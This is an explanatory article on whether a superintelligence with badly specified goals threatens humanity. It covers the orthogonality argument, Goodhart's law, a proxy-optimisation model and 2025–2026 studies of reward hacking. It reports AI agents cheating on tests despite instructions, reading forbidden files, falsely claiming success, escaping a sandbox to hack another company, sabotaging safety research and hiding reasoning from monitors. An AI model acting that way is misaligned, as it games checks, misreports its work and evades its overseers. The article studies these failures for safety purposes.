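# Superintelligence with badly specified goals: whether it threatens human existence, and why enhancing humans does not remove the need for alignment

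## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. For more than sixty years, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have warned that such a system could destroy humanity if it pursued a badly specified goal. A companion argument holds that enhancing humans, by making them more intelligent or connecting their brains to computers, would not by itself change the machine's goal, so its makers would still have to get that goal right. Both arguments have serious critics and neither is a proof, but each consists of steps that one can test separately.

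The basic problem can arise without superintelligence. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes more bottles than anyone can sell, and the unsold stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machinery works as programmed, but the program left out demand, which the owner cared about and took for granted. Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), also considered a learning machine that decides when to fire the weapons in a push-button war. It could not train on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe humanity out, so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country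 wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice national survival.

### Terms

The definition of superintelligence above comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An earlier version, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), excluded Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it was strong in only one narrow domain. The earlier version also excluded corporations and the scientific community. These can do things that no individual could, but they lack the integration of a single intellect and do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

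A goal, or objective, is whatever a system's behaviour reliably steers towards, whether its designers wrote it down or the system acquired it in training. A system can have a goal in this sense without having wishes or feelings. *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the chess program Stockfish as an example. When an opponent blocks one of its plans, Stockfish switches to another, and nothing the opponent does will make it play less hard. An ill-defined goal is vague, incomplete or wrong.

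Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. A misaligned system has goals that conflict with those intentions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes an example without extinction, a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable but that has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. Human enhancement means raising mental ability beyond its normal range. The candidate methods are drugs, genetics, brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both) and whole brain emulation (running a detailed computer model of a particular human brain).

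The "or" in the definition of alignment is a problem because a system could match its developers' intentions and still be terrible for everyone else. Bostrom distinguishes creators who deliberately build a superintelligence to serve only themselves from a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing its goals. The argument here is about the mistake. Deliberate misuse, whether by a selfish developer or by a terrorist with a powerful tool, is a different danger with different remedies. That danger would largely disappear if every developer had good intentions, but the mistake would still be possible.

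### The six premises

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives one of the more careful short statements of the argument on its page *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The argument assumes that nobody makes a special effort to reduce the danger, so its conclusion may not apply to a world that takes precautions. In full, it has six premises.

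1. People may build systems far more capable than themselves. This is false if progress stops short of that point for good, or if human beings already sit near the ceiling on the tasks that decide who holds power.
2. Some of those systems will pursue goals. This is false if people can get all the work they want from systems that do not steer persistently towards any outcome.
3. Those goals may be ill-defined, badly enough to matter. A dependable method of stating what people want and getting it into a machine would make this false.
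4. Greater intelligence will not repair the goals. This is false if any sufficiently intelligent system comes to adopt what its makers meant, as well as understanding it.
5. The systems will resist correction and gain power. This is false if capable agents with wrong goals generally let people change them or switch them off, and make do with the resources they have.
6. People will be unable to stop them. This is false if people, helped by their own tools and by other AI systems, keep enough power to contain a system that has gone wrong.

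MIRI bases its claim that people may build such systems mainly on hardware and on results in games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Engineers can add computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large a brain evolution could produce. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. AI Impacts replies that the room for improvement depends on the task. No machine can outperform a competent person at tic-tac-toe, and a designer twice as clever could not make forks twice as good. How much room there is in strategy, persuasion or weapons research is an open question, and success at Go is weak evidence about it because Go has fixed rules and an exact score. The argument from speed is harder to dismiss, since Wiener had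 already noted that a machine no more intelligent than its operators can still finish its task before they understand what it is doing.

Present AI systems are not superintelligent, but they can already carry out difficult operations that nobody asked for. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in an isolated software environment. During the tests, some of the agents found unexpected ways to communicate with each other, gained access to the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI realised this only afterwards. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, called the risk from existing models low, but warned that AI could soon become capable of improving itself.

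Some AI systems will almost certainly pursue goals in a weak sense, but it is doubtful that any will do so in a strong sense. AI Impacts counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically chooses actions that make some states of the world more probable than others, a definition that includes humans despite their inconsistency. Companies want such systems because they are useful, and training may produce them even when nobody intends it. MIRI goes further and argues that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, because events keep disrupting plans and only a system that keeps returning to its target will finish a long project.

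This supports persistence, but it does not obviously support pursuit without limit, which the later premises require. The chess engine Stockfish always plays to win, but it considers only moves on the board. AI Impacts offers the horse as a counterexample, since a weakly goal-directed horse is plausibly worth far more to its owner than one that zealously optimised for something. The argument therefore depends on how much single-mindedness useful work requires and whether developers can build useful systems that don't pursue goals without limit, and nobody has a good measure of either.

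Because all six premises have to hold, modest doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the argument as a whole. Someone who gave each premise 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give this route to catastrophe a probability of about 26 per cent. MIRI reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. Reaching 90 per cent through these six premises alone would require an average of about 98 per cent for each. AI Impacts calls the argument "suggestive but not watertight" and gives its conclusion only a non-negligible probability. It also warns that the answer depends on how far the goals diverge, how large the advantage in ability is and how easily a system can do damage, and that a chain of yes-or-no premises tends to hide these quantities.

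### Where the argument came from

Wiener was not the first to worry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, and a 1959 text in which the statistician I. J. Good described runaway machine improvement and the need for human-friendly goals. In a December 1959 lecture that became the 1960 article, Wiener added a clear statement of where the fault would lie. If people use a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The condition about interference matters because a wrong purpose is just an ordinary nuisance as long as somebody can stop the machine in time.

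Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, explained how machines might leave people far behind. An ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later debate is about that condition. Good nevertheless thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

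The best-known illustration is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists attempts to change its goal. Bostrom chose an arbitrary goal to counter the assumption that a very intelligent mind must have motives like a person's. He also favoured building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", since it could help against other dangers such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

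Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that an AI could be dangerous without malice, because people are made of matter that an indifferent AI might use for something else. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument the form most people now encounter. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, Bostrom combines three ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which gives reason to doubt that intelligence will correct a bad goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one agent shape the future unopposed. Bostrom concluded that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct".

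The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, brought the worry back to engineering practice in *Human Compatible* (2019). In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from that book, he blamed what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that people have specified. An account of his views from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got what he asked for. Russell is more hopeful than most writers in this tradition. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he proposed machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer to people.

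Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, made the bleakest case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Wiener and Bostrom had written as if designers would choose a goal and the machine would then have it. But developers now train large neural networks and cannot tell by inspecting them what goals result. MIRI therefore regards a badly specified goal as almost the lesser problem, because it thinks developers cannot yet give a machine a goal of their choosing at all.

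### The enhancement reply and the independence claim

A common reply to the argument is that people will become smarter too, or merge with the machines. This reply combines several ideas that bear on different premises. If enhanced people kept pace with AI, they could contain a system that went wrong, and the premise that nobody can stop it would be false. If people merged with AI through brain-computer interfaces, the human partner might supply the goals, and the premise about ill-defined goals would be in doubt. A more modest proposal, which assumes that somebody has to align AI, is to enhance researchers so that they can work out how.

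The independence claim, which answers the reply, holds that AI must be aligned whether or not humans are enhanced. Enhancing people does not change a machine's goal, so a misaligned system remains misaligned even if the people around it become cleverer. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and still strongly favour enhancement. In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they say that humans could not keep pace, and ask what use it would be for a person to run ten computers by thought if an AI could run a million of them, ten thousand times faster. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they explain that enhanced researchers would not have to match a superintelligence, only to become able enough to build one that was aligned and stable. They add, in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that humans come "pre-aligned"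 in ways that machines do not, because people share basic motivations and can usually follow one another's reasoning.

The independence claim could be false in two ways. Enhanced people might be able to contain any misaligned system indefinitely, so that its goals would matter little. Or humans and AI might merge so completely that no separate system with its own goals remained to be aligned.

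## How a stated goal comes to differ from the intended one

The argument's third premise, that a powerful system's goals may be specified badly enough to matter, probably has more direct evidence than any of the others, because developers of ordinary AI systems routinely run into badly specified goals. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems that people could still stop and retrain, so it shows how goals go wrong better than it shows how much harm a superintelligence with a wrong goal would do.

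### Vague, incomplete and wrong goals

A goal is vague when it leaves unclear which outcomes would satisfy it. Early in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had wanted to give its AI more personality and had built a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, to encourage a "nerdy" persona. The reward model happened to score outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures higher than similar outputs that did not. OpenAI then trained new models on outputs from the trained ones, which strengthened the habit. Nobody had asked for a model that mentioned goblins, but the goal of a "nerdy" persona was vague enough to allow it.

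An incomplete goal leaves out things that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of systems that choose which videos or posts to show people. These systems often maximise engagement, which is easy to compute from clicks and viewing time. Truthfulness, social cohesion and whether users think their time was well spent are much harder to measure, and leaving them out contributes to clickbait, misinformation and addiction. The goal of Wiener's bottle factory was also incomplete, because it ignored demand.

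A wrong goal specifies something entirely different from what was intended. In a well-known early case, researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game in which collecting power-ups raised the score. The AI drove the boat in circles to collect them and never finished the race.

The three kinds overlap in practice. A computer cannot optimise a vague goal until somebody turns it into something measurable, and this measurable version, called a proxy, is usually incomplete or wrong. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing the intended task.

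In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare specifying a machine's reward to writing a contract. Economists have long accepted that nobody can write a contract covering every circumstance, because foreseeing them all is impossible or too expensive, some terms cost too much to enforce, and new information turns up later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that perfect specification of a reward is routinely impossible too, even for careful designers, and that researchers should design for a permanent gap between what the machine optimises and what people want. Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps, partly because courts, custom and the other party's common sense fill them, so the analogy is worrying only to the extent that a machine lacks something equivalent.

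### Two places where the error enters

Designers can make a mistake in the objective they write down or measure. Training can also instil a goal that differs from the objective, even when the objective is correct. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the examples here, a system tries many actions and the training procedure makes the ones that scored well more likely. Because this procedure selects behaviour rather than copying the objective into the system, the system may end up pursuing anything that went along with high scores during training.

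Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a famous example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The reward was what the designers intended, but running right earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so training did not favour either goal. The agent learned to run right, and when somebody moved the coin, it still ran right just as competently.

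Something similar happened with software trained to detect pneumonia from chest scans. It picked up signs of which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero classes this as reward hacking, but it fits more naturally with the coin example, because the correct diagnoses were available in training and the fault lay in what the software learned from them.

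The two errors need different remedies. Designers can fix a bad objective by writing a better one. The coin reward was already right, so the remedy there is more varied training, with the coin in many places. This works only for differences between training and later use that the designers think of and can reproduce. Wiener raised the same difficulty about a machine that could train for war only on war games.

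It is harder to tell which goal training has instilled in a large language model. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to find out by giving OpenAI's model o3 beliefs about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading program would reward, then looking at cases where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on. This suggests that training had moved the model towards pursuing the score itself, which matches good work only while the grader is accurate.

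### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind this, which Demski and Garrabrant explain in *Embedded Agency* (2019).

Regressional Goodhart arises whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get tall players who are, on average, not as good as their height suggested. Suppose that an option's measured score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width centred on zero. The expected true value is then half the score. An option that scores 10 has an expected value of 5, which is still better than the 4 expected from an option that scores 8. Choosing the highest score therefore remains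 the right policy, and someone who knows about the error can correct for it when estimating the option's value.

Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. It occurs when optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the proxy no longer correlates with the goal. The correlation may have held in every case anyone had seen, but those cases were ordinary, and a powerful optimiser searches for extreme ones.

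The harm from hard optimisation depends on how common extreme errors are, which testing on ordinary cases will not reveal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), analysed the same simple model, M = G + ξ, in which M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. When the discrepancy follows a bell curve, they found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own distribution, very large discrepancies are much more common, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors, so choosing the top-scoring option does worse than choosing one with a merely good score.

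Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Optimising for that model's score then produces longer answers that are no better.

In adversarial Goodhart, somebody games the proxy deliberately. Thomas and Uminsky, in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), attribute this to adversaries, such as people who manipulate a ranking, but the optimised system can also do it. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see it in their experiments, because their models were too weak for such strategies. They warned that their results might no longer hold once models became strong enough to use them.

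### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when leaving something out of a goal is merely inefficient and when it is disastrous. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, and every attribute counts toward that limit, so once it is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. The person can change the world only through a robot, which is given a proxy for the person's goal that counts only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot changes the world step by step and, over time, pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

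They first prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could reduce it slightly to gain more of an attribute the proxy includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster, since the omitted attribute may matter little. The main theorem gives two conditions under which every fixed, incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below a chosen level, however low, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact, which here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, there is some incomplete proxy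 for which the loss is not guaranteed.

Suppose a city has 30 units of land to divide between housing (a), transport (b) and parkland (c), so a + b + c is at most 30. The true value of a plan is ln a + ln b + ln c, so each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. The planning system's proxy includes only housing and transport.

| Housing, transport, parkland | Proxy value | True value |
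|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 4.16 | 6.24 |
| 11, 11, 8 | 4.80 | 6.88 |
| 14.5, 14.5, 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 14.995, 14.995, 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 |

At first the system benefits the city by using six idle units of land for housing and transport, which raises the true value from 6.24 to 6.88, close to the best possible 6.91. Anyone checking at this stage would conclude that the proxy works. After that, housing and transport can grow only by taking parkland. When less than about 2.8 units of parkland remain, the city is worse off than when it started, although the proxy has risen throughout. Cutting parkland from 1 unit to 0.01 adds about 0.07 to the proxy and takes more than 4.5 off the true value. Each further tenfold cut lowers the true value by another 2.3, without limit, and raises the proxy by less than 0.001.

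The true value can fall without limit because the logarithm of c goes to minus infinity as c approaches zero, so no amount of housing can make up for losing the last of the parkland. This is absurd for parks but a fair approximation for food or breathable air. If the value of parkland were ln(1 + c) instead, the true value would start at 6.36 and never fall below about 5.42, a real but limited loss. If the three uses were perfect substitutes, so that the value was a + b + c, the system would raise it from 24 to 30 and losing the parks would do no harm. Under the original formula, a law reserving one unit for parkland would stop the fall at 5.35. And if parks occupied land that was useless for building, the system would have no reason to convert them.

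The theorem also assumes that the optimisation never stops and that the proxy never changes. It doesn't specify how quickly utility falls, so the decline could take hours or centuries. "Arbitrarily low utility" describes the value of a mathematical function, and predicting extinction from it requires a separate argument that people need the omitted attribute to survive. The theorem does establish that good early results are no evidence of good later ones, and that once the easy gains have gone, a better optimiser of an incomplete proxy produces worse results.

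Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two main remedies. One is to forbid the robot to change anything its goal leaves out. In the example, it would stop at (11, 11, 8). This remedy is difficult because the designers must protect many things they have not listed, and perhaps have not thought of.

The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy as they go. On the most pessimistic assumptions this fails too, because a robot could destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. The safest policy is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up an omitted attribute only to gain something that counts. People can then add to the proxy whichever attribute they would currently value an extra unit of most. At (11, 11, 8) an extra unit of land is worth about 1/8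 as parkland and 1/11 as housing, so the city should add parkland to the proxy. Repeating such corrections guarantees improvement, and combining them with the ban on side effects leads to the optimum, here (10, 10, 10).

This resembles the planned renegotiation that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, in which the parties deliberately sign an incomplete contract and expect to revise it. It works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not obstruct their corrections. Both conditions hold for a recommendation system whose owners review it every week, but according to the argument's later premises, neither holds for a superintelligence.

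### From simple games to language models

Early reward hacking looked more accidental than strategic. Rogero recalls examples collected by researchers at DeepMind. A simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball instead hovered in front of it, which made the human evaluator think it had succeeded. A simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator to slide along horizontally. These systems had no concept of cheating and simply happened upon behaviour that scored well, which training then made more frequent.

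Gao and colleagues studied this problem in language models under controlled conditions. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then optimised answers against the smaller models. With mild optimisation, both the smaller models and the large model scored the answers higher, but under strong optimisation the large model's scores fell while the smaller models' scores kept rising. The city example follows the same pattern, though the "true" value in this experiment was itself only a reward model's score.

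Reward models still have this problem. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight open-source models on pairs of answers, one good and one doctored to exploit weaknesses in scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1 per cent of pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50. Some kinds of doctoring worked much more often. On "hedge stripping", which removes an answer's qualifications, one model scored the good answer higher only 21 per cent of the time. Greater size did not solve the problem, since the largest model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

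By 2025 some systems' exploits looked less accidental. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, found frontier models exploiting visible tests, copying cached answers and tampering with the timer that measured their programs' speed. In one set of trials, whose results Rogero reproduces, models hacked in 80 per cent of attempts with the original instructions. The rate was still 80 per cent when the instructions added "Please do not cheat", and 70 per cent when they added "Please do not reward hack" or appealed to the work's importance for Alzheimer's research. It was 95 per cent when they asked models to use only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

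*Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, written by a participant in a one-week training project, repeated part of this with o3. On a task of speeding up a training program, o3 hacked in all ten runs. Clarifying the instructions did not help, but a different prompt that described the situation more fully reduced the figure to three in ten. The result confirms that METR's observation was not a quirk of its own set-up, but it shows little about exact rates because ten runs are very few and an AI judge classified them.

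METR concluded in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the systems knew such cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. This rules out simple misunderstanding and is relevant to whether a smarter system would correct its own goal. The report also describes a milder case that involved no cheating. When METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review, because the tests measured only part of what makes code good.

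### The measurements of 2026

The broadest recent test is *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the Center for AI Safety. It gave nine AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories, from mathematical research to board games, and most of the assignments included a planted opportunity to cheat. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's hidden data point to a file with the answer. The agent is counted as cheating if it tries to open the file, but not if it only notices the clue. The instructions make clear in ordinary terms that the work should be honest, usually without listing what the agent may not do.

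Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7, and seven of the nine agents were above 45 per cent. Rates also varied widely by type of task. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 per cent of board games but in every knowledge-work assignment. GPT-6 Astra never looked for the existing solution in software engineering, but opened the planted proof or otherwise cheated in 90 per cent of the mathematical tasks. Even Opus 5.5, which had the lowest overall rate, cheated in 62 per cent of the mathematical tasks.

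In one recorded run, Claude Opus 5 was designing proteins for what it had been told was an assessment of its own ability. After seven of its designs were rejected, it went looking for a colleague's files. Its reasoning summary included a statement that it should not look at or copy them, but it read one with its next command. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. Cheating was no less common in episodes where an agent said it suspected that somebody was testing its honesty.

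Phan and colleagues planted these temptations on purpose, so the figures do not estimate how often the same agents cheat at work. They also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the particular opportunities they planted. The wording of the task also affects how often agents cheat. An earlier chess test had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, which leaves it unclear whether using one is forbidden. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their chess ability, cheating fell sharply. For evidence from everyday use, Rogero cites an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken review. Both were common, and nearly 2 per cent of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

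The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems hack more. A consistent increase would strengthen the argument about superintelligence. Phan and colleagues found that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they came across an opportunity. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) covers five suites of tests and reports that violations generally rose from one model release to the next, with exceptions, up to the releases of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. It presents this trend only as a description of the releases, because the rates also depend on how many loopholes each task offers. Rogero lists two other studies that found the same upward trend, except among GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found less hacking in more capable models. Roth and colleagues, in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), tested models on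 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its hacking in another.

For such reasons *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, advises against pooling these rates into one number and draws no general conclusion about scale from them. It does report that on one test of tool use, the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 per cent. Training may therefore affect this behaviour more than capability does.

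More capable systems seem able to hack in more ways. Rogero, who writes for MIRI, an organisation with a firm view of the danger, traces a progression in 2026 from retrieving published answers to working around blocked websites and, in July, to the attack on Hugging Face. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing and looked for the encrypted answers, succeeding twice and failing sixteen times. A system that rarely hacks but can break into a company's servers may be more dangerous than one that constantly fakes its unit tests.

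### When hacking spreads, and a partial remedy

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence that training which teaches a model to cheat on programming tasks can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes how researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. According to Rogero, it also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who judged the model by chatting to it would have thought the problem was solved.

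Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still hack, but it is then following instructions, so training no longer rewards disobedience. Strict prohibitions had the opposite effect, as The Decoder's headline indicates. When a model hacks despite a ban and earns a high score, training reinforces its disobedience. That explanation is plausible, but Rogero notes that the effect is still poorly understood and has gaps. Anthropic adds on its Alignment Science Blog that developers may find it hard to choose an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

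Developers might try to permanently change what a model believes reward hacking means, instead of reminding it in every prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this on an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-aligned AI. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into the code. For comparison, they trained models on a repaired version without these loopholes. The documents did not protect the model against wider misalignment.

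Other countermeasures target the hacking directly. Tests that are harder to exploit reduce it, though more capable systems find more ways round them. Many models also write out their reasoning before acting, and monitors can search that text for signs of cheating. But if developers penalise what the monitor finds, passing the monitor becomes another proxy for the intended goal, and Rogero reports that models can learn to hide their reasoning and go on hacking.

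### Automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports more encouraging results. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to mitigate ten known failures, including deception, power seeking and reward hacking. They worked in teams of five on small open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score on several benchmarks. It could see the results of the other agents in its team but never the test questions. The researchers kept one further benchmark hidden until the end to check whether improvements were genuine.

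The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size and, for almost every failure, also appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

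In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment test, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Using a weaker system to help align a stronger one is the arrangement that would matter for superintelligence, though the gap in ability here was small.

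The study gives good reason to think that automated research can quickly and cheaply find ways to reduce a failure once somebody can measure it. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour, compared with 150 for a human researcher. The study does not show that the agents made any model aligned in general. They worked only on failures that already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is where much reward hacking comes from. The benchmarks are also proxies for good behaviour in actual use, so Goodhart's law applies to them.

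Monitoring caught the agents themselves cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that random variation would improve its score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The study reported no method produced by cheating. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

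Such a programme can fail even without cheating. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that alignment research includes important tasks with no clear test of success, where people and AI systems may overlook the same systematic errors. The results would then look convincing, and developers would release a misaligned system believing they had aligned it. Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable answers partly to avoid this danger, so their success does not show that it can be avoided on tasks without such answers.

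## Whether greater intelligence would correct a wrong goal

A common objection is that a superintelligence would know better than to pursue a badly specified goal. If it can outthink every human scientist, it can surely work out that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the whole earth turned into them. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett find that people make a similar unspoken assumption about ordinary AI, that a system which performs better will also behave better.

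A superintelligence would almost certainly understand what people meant, but that does not mean it would do it. Humans understand that sex is pleasurable because it led their ancestors to reproduce, yet they do not conclude that contraception is wrong. MIRI used this example in its 2017 technical agenda to argue that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal must also be built to pursue it. The deliberate cheating that METR observed in current systems is a small-scale example of understanding a goal without pursuing it.

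### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this distinction into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

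The thesis draws support from the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about what people want and still have no motive to provide it. But the thesis could still hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

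Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any goal an agent could feasibly work towards, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be more complicated, less efficient or more defective than an agent with a different goal, so the only difficulty in designing its thinking comes from the goal itself.

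Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens offer people a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still grow food. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way. The strong form would be false if such an agent could keep its goal only by failing to notice that it was pointless, and if this failure made the agent worse at everything else.

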